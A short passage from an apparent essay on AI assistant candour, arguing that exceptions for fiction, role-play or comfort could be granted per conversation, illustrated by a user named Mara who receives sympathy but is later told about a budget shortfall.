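Even a narrow minimum of candour needs exceptions for fiction, role-play and times when someone only wants comfort. A user could ask for these exceptions in a particular conversation instead of switching candour off permanently. Mara could then get uncritical sympathy after a row with her manager, and the assistant would still tell her about the shortfall in her budget when she came back to write her resignation letter.
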